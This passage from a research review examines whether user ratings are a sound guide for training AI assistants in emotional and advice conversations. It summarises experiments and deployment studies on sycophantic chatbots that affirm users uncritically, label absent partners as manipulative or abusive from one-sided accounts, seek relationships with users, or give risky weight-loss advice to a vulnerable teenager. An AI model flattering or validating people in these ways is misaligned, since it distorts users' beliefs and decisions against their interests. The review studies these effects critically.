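| User has low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User has medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| User has high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. She asks what someone should do to lose weight if they dislike gyms and expensive diet plans, and doesn't mention her illness. The assistant tells her to eat fewer calories than she burns, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but for her the restriction and measuring could trigger a relapse. The reply does tell people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only after all the instructions. The judge gave the reply 5 without her profile and no more than 3 with it.

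Only the judge had the profile, so the lower score doesn't show that the assistant was careless. Kempermann and colleagues therefore tested whether it would help if users disclosed more. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. With five facts, the informed judge's scores for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between informed and uninformed scores shrank from just over 2 points to about 1.3 or 1.4 for health advice, and from about 1.8 to between 0.7 and 0.9 for financial advice.

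Adding context to the prompt therefore narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because the researchers seem to have averaged absolute differences, so random differences in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out. For example, for medium-vulnerability users asking GPT-5 about money, the average scores differed by 0.14 before any facts were added, but the reported gap was 0.46. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the larger gap that remained in health advice.

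Deciding which facts a rater needs is also hard. The professionals ranked the 14 facts by relevance to safe advice. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.38 for mental health and stress, and 0.15 for substance use and risky habits. Experts might disagree just as much about what an annotator should know about Hannah.

The size of the score drops is uncertain too. Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. The informed judge's instructions also allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. That rule alone could account for about half of the two-point drop.

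### Praise for cutting off family, and other supportive replies

Whether emotional support helps can depend just as much on the user's circumstances. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped speaking to her mother, and the assistant replies, "I'm proud of you for protecting your peace." If her mother used to hit her and she has friends nearby, the praise may help her keep to a hard decision. If she has drifted away from her friends and her mother was the last person who still phoned, the same praise encourages her to give up her only regular contact. An annotator who sees only this exchange can't tell which situation she is in.

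Child-safety experts who assessed chatbot replies for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also said there is often no single right response to a vulnerable young person. One described how hard it was to decide what to say to a child with an absent parent.

Encouraging closeness isn't a safe default either. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a Brazilian user whom ChatGPT advised on building a relationship with a relative. A language model rated the conversation 7 out of 7 for safety when it wasn't given the user's history, and 1 when it was told that the relative had abused the user in childhood.

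In another of their cases, a user in Pakistan asked how to respond to an ex-partner's messages. ChatGPT was sympathetic and suggested professional help, and the conversation scored 6. It scored 1 when judged with the user's history, which included severe suicidal thoughts and self-punishing rumination, because ChatGPT's speculation about what the ex-partner was thinking could feed the user's insecurities. Telling Hannah "You're right, he was manipulating you" also makes a claim about what an ex-partner was thinking, and whether it was safe to say could depend on her mental health as well as on what he did.

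These cases come from 5,657 real health conversations, donated by 427 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to build a profile, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score the replies with and without it. They classed a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. Adding the profiles raised the high-risk share from 29% to 45%, and about one in four conversations classed as low-risk without a profile were high-risk with one. For conversations about emotional well-being, the high-risk share rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the country.

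About three times as many scores fell as rose, whereas random inconsistency in the judge would have raised about as many as it lowered. The instructions could still have biased the judge, since they again allowed a one-point deduction for vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the deduction did not produce the result, because the separate scores for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards also worsened, and their criteria were identical in both versions.

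That makes the one-point rule an unlikely explanation for the whole drop. But the informed judge first had to work through a list of ways the user might be vulnerable, which could have made it more pessimistic about everything. Giving it a different user's profile would show how much of the drop came from looking for problems and how much came from the facts about the actual user.

A developer who collected labels from informed raters would also need to give the reward model the profiles those raters saw. Otherwise the profiles would be hidden context, and the reward model would favour direct weight-loss advice for the 17-year-old too, because it suits most people who ask for it.

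### Whether people react to context as strongly

Both safety studies used language models as judges, and people may react less strongly to the same information. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had both people and language models choose between two assistants' replies to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" They invented details about the user, such as high blood pressure. In one condition, only the evaluators saw these details.

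The details reversed the language models' overall preference in all three pairs of assistants, although one pair had started almost level. The details did not reverse people's overall preference in any pair. GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 39% to 54% when language models judged, but only from 40% to 41% when people did. People agreed with one another about 3 to 5 percentage points more often when they had the details, but these increases were not statistically significant.

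Malaviya and colleagues suggest that language models systematically check whether a reply meets each stated requirement. If so, a language model may mark a reply down for every risk in a profile, even ones a person would consider minor. However, people judged only 100 questions per pair, and individual changes of mind could have cancelled out in the totals. Most of the questions had little to do with safety, and people might react more strongly to a history of anorexia than to a preference for short answers. The direction of the safety results is more trustworthy than their size.

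### How much of the conversation to show

In *Context Does Matter* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke varied how much of a conversation human annotators saw. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and treated the recommender as the assistant. Three annotators judged whether each reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was. When judging usefulness, they always saw the user's next message as well. The table shows how much the annotators agreed, measured by kappa.

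| What annotators saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the history | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The full history | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4's summary of the history | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| An early message in which the user stated a preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Annotators rated replies more favourably when they saw none of the conversation history, probably because they had no evidence against the reply. They agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the history, but less about usefulness when they saw all of it. Some users said they would watch a film they had earlier mentioned seeing, and annotators disagreed about how to judge the recommendation. An annotator who read all of Hannah's conversation could face a similar conflict if Hannah thanked the assistant for a reply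 that the earlier turns didn't support.

Annotators agreed more when they saw a single message in the user's own words than when they saw GPT-4's summaries. They complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotion, which would matter more in Hannah's conversation than in one about films. But with 40 conversations, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the users themselves, so they could measure whether the annotators agreed with each other but not whether the annotators were right.

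Annotators may also ignore the context they are given. In preliminary tests for *Toxicity Detection* (2020), crowdworkers who saw more of the preceding comments tended to disregard the context completely. So the researchers showed only the discussion's title and the previous comment, and had workers compare that comment's toxicity with that of the comment being rated, so that they had to read both.

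Even when annotators read the context, their labels often stay the same. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared labels for 10,000 online posts with and without the post each one replied to. The toxicity score usually didn't change. When it did, the context usually made the post seem less toxic.

Other studies of abusive language differ on whether more context makes raters harsher. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), one found that context changed 5% of labels on 250 Wikipedia comments, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In another, showing the whole preceding thread reduced the share of 8,000 tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. Similarly, an annotator who learned that Hannah's former partner had been reading her phone might well judge the blunt reply less harshly.

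### Seeing the user's next message

Annotators who read the user's next message learn how the user took the reply. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), the same three researchers had 84 crowdworkers rate 100 replies from the film conversations on scales from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the user's request and the reply, while others also saw the user's next message.

The median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56 when workers saw the user's next message, because they could now see that a user had already watched the film or disliked something about it. Without that message, they had rated usefulness much as they rated relevance. Seeing it also moved their usefulness scores closer to two experts' ratings of user satisfaction, with the correlation rising from 0.55 to 0.66.

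For relevance ratings, agreement between workers fell from 0.70 to 0.57, and the correlation with the experts' ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Workers often gave high relevance scores to off-topic recommendations that the user accepted, and low scores to suitable recommendations that the user rejected. They seem to have adopted the user's verdict even when asked whether the reply fitted the request.

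The researchers also examined the half of the replies with the most initial disagreement, and report that the next message improved agreement on at least 30% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they split the replies at the median level of disagreement. If they used a separate median for each condition, as many replies must have moved into the high-disagreement half as moved out of it.

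Annotators can often reasonably adopt users' verdicts on film recommendations, because users know which films they have seen. If Hannah's next message were "Thank you, I needed to hear that", an annotator could infer that the reply had comforted her, but not whether the man had manipulated her. An annotator who raised both scores would be copying her approval, along with any effect flattery had on it, so the annotator's scores would no longer be independent of hers.

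### What information leaves unexplained

These experiments can't show how much of the gap between users and outsiders comes from missing information, because none of them compared the outsiders' ratings with the users' own. The closest evidence is from the film study, where the correlation between usefulness scores and the experts' satisfaction ratings was 0.55 without the next message and 0.66 with it. Squaring those correlations suggests that the usefulness scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in satisfaction ratings without the next message and 44% with it. More than half remained unexplained, though some of that was noise. The experts were also outsiders, so their satisfaction ratings can't stand in for the users' own.

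In the study by Numaya and colleagues, outsiders predicted users' judgements poorly even after reading emotional conversations in full. Missing turns can't explain that result, although facts the users never typed might explain part of it.

More information could widen the gap. Suppose Hannah gives the reply 6 out of 7 and an annotator who sees one exchange gives it 4. Learning that she has had suicidal thoughts might lower the annotator's score to 2, while learning about the phone-reading might raise it to 5. In the safety studies, information about vulnerable users mostly lowered scores. If users tend to rate validating replies higher than outsiders do, telling outsiders about a user's vulnerabilities would often move their ratings further from the user's, even if it made their judgements sounder.

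Personal stake, emotional state and the time of judgement could explain much of the remaining disagreement, but no published study of emotional conversations appears to have varied them separately from what the rater knows. To do this, researchers could ask Hannah to write down everything relevant that she hadn't typed, and show her notes to half of the annotators along with the transcript. The next morning, she could rate the reply she received and a similar reply to a stranger whose full account she had read. If she consistently rated the reply to her more generously, and other users did the same, personal stake would be a likelier explanation than missing information.

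## Experiments with people in live conversations

Researchers can also change how the assistant behaves instead of what a rater knows. They randomly assign people to a more or less affirming version, ask how much they liked it, and measure how the conversation affected their beliefs, plans or well-being. If people prefer one version but do worse with it, their approval is a poor guide for choosing between the two.

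### Hearing that you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered experiments about quarrels, with 2,405 participants in the United States. They posted an earlier version under the same title in 2025, which covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Participants didn't know that the forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read one reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"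 or the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower affirmed participants scored than criticised ones, on scales with a maximum of 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (tone also varied) | Imagined conflict (supposed author also varied) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
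| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirming replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends than critical replies did, and people rated the affirming replies more highly. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote to the other person in it. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

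The imagined conflicts resemble a detached condition, and the real ones resemble an immersed condition. Research on flattery suggests that people with a personal stake should value affirmation more, but affirmation raised quality ratings no more for real conflicts than for imagined ones. Its effects on belief and willingness to repair were clearly smaller for real conflicts.

The averages can be roughly estimated from the published differences and percentages. In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, people rated how right they were at about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after affirmation, compared with about 4.2 and 5.2 for real conflicts. Affirmed participants were almost equally sure of themselves in both cases, but criticized participants conceded less when the conflict was real. Willingness to repair was about 5.2 after criticism and 3.7 after affirmation in the imagined conflicts,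 compared with 4.9 and 4.4 in the real ones. People affirmed about a real conflict were still fairly willing to make amends, perhaps because they had a relationship to lose.

This comparison is loose because the experiments also differed in conversation length and the kind of conflict. Annotators also usually aren't told to imagine being the user. But the imagined conflicts show that people can favour affirmation even when they have nothing at stake. An annotator who tries to take Hannah's perspective may prefer "You're right, he was manipulating you" for much the same reasons she does.

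Participants rated a reply's quality about 0.6 points lower when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but the reply swayed them just as much. A warm, informal tone did not change how much a reply swayed them.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with condemnation. A developer's alternative to "You're right" would more likely be a guarded reply than telling Hannah she had treated the man badly. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much affirmation raised people's certainty and how much criticism lowered it. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

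Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts either, so someone who became less willing to apologise may have been misled, or may have stopped apologising for something that wasn't their fault.

Participants called the assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often when it affirmed them as when it criticised them. By contrast, the outside readers studied by Rehani and colleagues easily told flattering chatbots from challenging ones. But they saw a smaller difference in uncritical agreement between the two when the conversation was personal than when it was about a moral question. Agreement may be easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else, but the two teams asked different questions about different chatbots.

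### Three weeks with an affirming assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validation from it. The affirming and neutral assistants had the same instructions about tone, so differences between them are more likely to come from agreement than from tone.

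In the team's experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming assistant did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Criticism may therefore account for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in their results on quarrels, although blaming someone else isn't quite the same as believing oneself to be right.

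In five further experiments with 3,075 people, Ibrahim and colleagues mainly studied how affirming AI affects relationships with friends and family. Participants said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths more from people close to them than from AI. But when other participants discussed a personal problem with an assistant, the affirming version provided more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more recognition (by 0.73) than the neutral one. It did not provide more practical advice or new perspectives. In another experiment, people who had just talked to the affirming assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

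The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm. Users of the affirming version felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice than users of the neutral version. They did not feel more understood by other people or show more intellectual humility, and their emotional well-being was no better.

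Users of the affirming assistant also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference is small enough that a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would report more satisfaction than a randomly chosen user of the affirming one about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

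Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people found human company less satisfying when they compared it with the affirming assistant. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the affirming group the gap was 0.13. Hannah might find a friend's questions tiresome after an evening with an assistant that accepted everything she said. However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure. A fourth group used no assistant but did not complete the weekly surveys, so the affirming assistant may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it.

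In the last experiment, 500 people briefly tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

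### Liking and wanting

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom for four weeks and had them rate every conversation. Of these, 2,028 enrolled to talk to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and the other 1,506 had a single session and a follow-up a month later. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either emotional and personal topics or political ones.

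They also varied how strongly the assistant, a version of Meta's Llama, sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it writes. At positive strengths the assistant was warm, talked about itself and expressed interest in the user, while at negative strengths it was formal and distant. Seeking a relationship is different from agreeing with users, although in separate tests the stronger settings also made the model more sycophantic.

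Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when people keep scrolling through an app they no longer enjoy.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from the relationship-seeking versions losing their appeal and half from people growing to like the distant ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. In this case, people still preferred the relationship-seeking versions on the last day, but the preference had been nearly three times as large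 on the first.

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. After a month, but not after a single session, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher than users of the distant ones on inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

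At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But people did not say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions significantly more often than to the distant ones. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to an ending.

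Attachment can also deepen in a healthy friendship after the novelty fades. Kirk and colleagues argue that the attachment they observed was different, because people felt less understood by the assistant as the month went on. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral assistant. The studies used different assistants and questions, so it's unclear which result would apply to Hannah.

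The averages also hide differences between people. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting both increased over the month. Another 23% wanted the assistant more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking versions than with distant ones. It was about 9 points more common among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version than among those who discussed politics with a distant one. However, the classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so it could include people whose feelings barely changed.

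Using a relationship-seeking assistant for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health (0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations), and the margins of error make a benefit larger than about 0.1 unlikely. People felt a little better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, but this boost shrank over the month. Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed emotions had not. Kirk and colleagues therefore think emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, though they hadn't randomly assigned people to one session or a month.

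If Hannah gave the assistant fewer thumbs-ups each week but opened it more often, a developer looking at ratings would conclude that its appeal was falling, while one looking at usage would conclude that it was succeeding. Neither figure would show whether she was recovering from the break-up.

### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model. They left one at its default and gave the other three written instructions. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy first and keep its position under social pressure, and the two sycophantic versions to validate users, one gently and the other strongly.

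The researchers first measured accuracy by repeatedly challenging each version's answers to factual questions. Then 200 people used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Another 198 used one to get feedback on two emails they had written.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Improvement in writing (0–5 scale) |
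|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it less than the default. These ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy test used different questions and participants never saw its results. The objective version's instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and push back directly. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it.

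Opinions changed about equally often with every version, and the final emails were of similar quality. After adjusting for first-draft quality, the objective version's advantage over the default was 0.03 points, and an advantage of more than about 0.2 is unlikely given the margin of error. However, nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, so they may not have needed much help.

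Confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default. The overall difference between versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even if the difference is real, becoming less confident about a contested policy could be a benefit.

Users did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Judging from the table, the strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher than the default for respect and 0.12 lower for satisfaction. One reason may be that the default was already agreeable, matching users' stated views on 72% to 80% of the questions in three standard tests.

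### When affirmation costs approval

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found evidence that extra affirmation can lower approval. About 1,500 people each worked through 10 of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Most tasks affected their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more affirming one.

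The ordinary chatbot was somewhat sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the user's leaning. Even so, it drew people away from their first inclinations, narrowing the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot mentioned enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. It also reduced users' errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

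With the more affirming chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap between people with opposite leanings was about the same as without a chat. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and were perhaps slightly less keen to use it again. But it made them more certain of their decisions, while apparently reducing their errors less. In this experiment, a developer would have chosen the better version by relying on users' ratings, but not by relying on their confidence.

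An assistant can point out an overlooked rule in a tax problem because it has the whole problem in front of it. But it has only Hannah's account of her former partner, so it is less able to correct that account if it is one-sided, although it can still ask about what she left out.

The results of these experiments conflict less once one looks at which versions people were comparing.

| Versions compared | Subject | Which one people preferred |
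|---|---|---|
| Affirming or condemning (Cheng and colleagues) | Own past conflicts | Affirming |
| Affirming, neutral or challenging (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Personal advice | Affirming |
| Default or objective (Naveed and Fain) | Policy questions | Default |
| Default or strongly sycophantic (Naveed and Fain) | Policy questions | No clear difference |
| Default or more affirming (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Decision tasks | Default |
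| Moderately or strongly relationship-seeking (Kirk and colleagues) | Emotional or political topics | Moderately |

People seem to dislike assistants that criticise them or withhold support, but to gain little from more affirmation than ordinary assistants already give. Preference data could therefore show a strong taste for affirmation or none, depending on which replies a developer asks people to compare. But none of these experiments let people with a personal conflict choose between a default assistant and one that agreed with them more. Someone in Hannah's state might want more agreement than someone estimating a tax bill would.

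### Approval as a guide to benefit

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, these experiments can show whether the version people like more on average, which would win an A/B test, also helps them more. It did in the decision tasks, but for companionship and personal advice, the versions people liked more brought no lasting benefit that the researchers could measure.

The same averages can't show whether a thumbs-up is a good label for a single reply. Suppose people add two points to their rating when a reply has helped them, and half a point when it has affirmed them. If an affirming version helps 50% of its users and a guarded one helps 60%, the affirming version gains 1.5 points on average and the guarded one 1.2. An A/B test based on ratings would favor the less helpful version, even though the ratings within each version would still separate helpful replies from unhelpful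 ones. To find out whether real ratings separate them, researchers would need to relate each person's rating to that person's outcome, as psychotherapy researchers did with clients' ratings and recovery.

Ratings also depend on what people are asked, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user found a reply engaging or helpful. Kirk and colleagues' participants found relationship-seeking versions more engaging than distant ones but no more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings of both stayed steady over the month. A developer who had asked them only about helpfulness would not have overestimated the appeal of warmth. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the affirming assistant as more helpful than the neutral one, so asking about helpfulness doesn't always remove the effect of affirmation.

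Cheng and colleagues asked for fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people. The participants were looking back on a quarrel, whereas Hannah is in the middle of a break-up. If strong emotion makes agreement more welcome, her approval of a reply could be a worse guide to her long-term interests than the participants' approval was to theirs.

None of the five teams reports asking people to rate an earlier reply again. In the fourth week, Kirk and colleagues collected ratings of that week's conversations. These ratings show that the warmer versions were becoming less appealing, but not whether anyone regretted acting on advice they had liked in the first week.

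## Ratings given by users of deployed assistants

People who use an assistant in daily life sometimes return to a conversation after acting on the assistant's advice, and a few of them then rate a reply. Sharma and colleagues compared user ratings from more than half a million Claude conversations with a language model's assessment of whether each conversation could harm the user. Users approved of flagged conversations more often than of conversations in general. The exception was users who had acted on the assistant's words or judgements, many of whom expressed regret.

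### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's treatment, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it.

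| Form of potential | What happens | How it might look for Hannah |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms doubtful claims or states guesses as facts | It tells her the man was manipulating her |
| Delegated value judgements | The user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or who is good | She asks whether she owes him an explanation and treats the answer as final |
| Outsourced actions | The user hands over decisions or wording that should express her values | It drafts a message to him and she sends it unchanged |

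Each form has four grades: none, mild, moderate and severe. The grades depend heavily on repetition. Asking for the assistant's moral opinion now and then is mild, doing so regularly is moderate, and trusting only the assistant's ethical guidance is severe. A grade therefore describes how a conversation develops over time, unlike a thumbs-up, which is a rating at a single moment.

### How common it was

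The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining 110,000 or so. Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates for the full sample.

| Form of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
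|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Outsourced actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, compared with under 1% for software development. Rates also rose with the user's vulnerability, which includes acute distress and major disruptions such as a break-up. But the same model graded both vulnerability and potential from the same transcript, so its grade for one may have influenced its grade for the other.

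The researchers then searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations flagged for distorted beliefs and about one in fifty of those flagged for outsourced actions. Sharma and colleagues consider both rates underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may not return to the conversation to say so.

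The rates of severe potential could be too high. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the research, suspected that the rate of false alarms alone could exceed rates this low. Severe distorted beliefs account for about 1,100, or 1%, of the conversations that Opus graded, so a false alarm in one of every hundred conversations could account for all of them.

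One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales to check Opus's grades. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are too few to detect a 1% error rate. The first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. The rates are therefore better evidence of where the risk is concentrated than of exactly how common it is.

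### Which conversations got worse

Conversations that could distort the user's beliefs mostly escalated. Typically, the user sought confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. The assistant seldom invented facts and more often agreed with something the user already believed, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling.

In one group of these conversations, which concerned marriages, the assistant called the behaviour of the user's spouse "textbook abuse" or "gaslighting" after hearing only the user's account, and users' descriptions of their spouses became more absolute. When some users offered context in the spouse's favour, the assistant typically treated it as evidence that they were minimising the abuse. If Hannah had mentioned at turn 30 that her former partner had apologised for the lie, a reply of this kind would have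 treated the apology as a reason to distrust him.

Conversations in which users delegated value judgements were mostly stable. Users asked for repeated moral verdicts about the same situation, and the verdicts did not become more extreme. Conversations in which users outsourced actions were also most often stable, with users returning for the next message or decision, but a substantial number escalated.

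Stable conversations may be harder for an annotator to recognise as harmful than escalating ones, because every exchange may look ordinary. A late exchange from an escalating conversation may contain a claim extreme enough to look wrong on its own. Suppose Hannah asks for the fortieth time what to text her former partner and receives a sensible draft. An annotator who saw only that exchange would have little reason to object, because any problem would lie in how often she has asked.

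These findings are fairly coarse. Opus summarised groups of similar conversations and then classified the summaries, so 132 descriptions represent 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could have missed a user who handed over more decisions each week but whose requests stayed the same within each conversation.

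### What users approved of

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited period but keeps rated ones for longer. To analyze approval, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential scored above that baseline for all three forms. The researchers report the same pattern across topics, so it isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than coding help. If the flags had been mostly random errors, flagged conversations would have scored about the same as the rest, so the classifier was evidently detecting something that correlated with approval, whether or not it was harm.

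When the transcript suggested that the harm had occurred, approval was well below the baseline if users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, but it stayed above the baseline if they had adopted false beliefs.

The figure for value judgements is the weakest of these. Sharma and colleagues found no such case among the 1.5 million conversations, and they had no real examples to test that classifier on. The evidence about actions is stronger, though they had only a handful of examples to test that classifier on.

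The contrast between actions and beliefs is also partly due to how the researchers identified the cases. They judged that an action went against someone's values largely from expressions of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly" or "you made me do stupid things". People who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Signs of a distorted belief included "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. If a hundred people sent a message the assistant had drafted and seventy were glad they had, those seventy would probably not appear among the harmful cases. The low approval therefore doesn't show that most people who act on an assistant's advice come to regret it.

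The data do show that some users' later judgements are negative, and that a thumbs button can record them if the user returns. Hannah's thumbs-up at one in the morning would count towards the high approval of flagged conversations. If she came back the next day, wrote that she wished she hadn't sent the message and tapped the thumbs-down, she would count towards the low approval among users who had acted. But the data compare different people, those who expressed regret and those who didn't, so they can't show how often one person's approval turns into regret.

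False beliefs are a harder problem for a developer, because the user may never notice anything to regret. Most users who adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, even though some had ended relationships, lost money or run into legal trouble. Asking for a rating a month later would help only if the user had discovered the error by then.

### Whether the users or the classifier were mistaken

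Opus took no part in the conversations, so the finding again compares a detached judge with immersed users, and either could be wrong. The researchers instructed Opus to treat confident claims about another person's motives as distortion, because an assistant can't know them. "You're right, he was manipulating you" would count against the conversation even if the man had manipulated Hannah. In that case, her approval could be the sounder judgement, although the assistant would still have been more certain than its evidence allowed.

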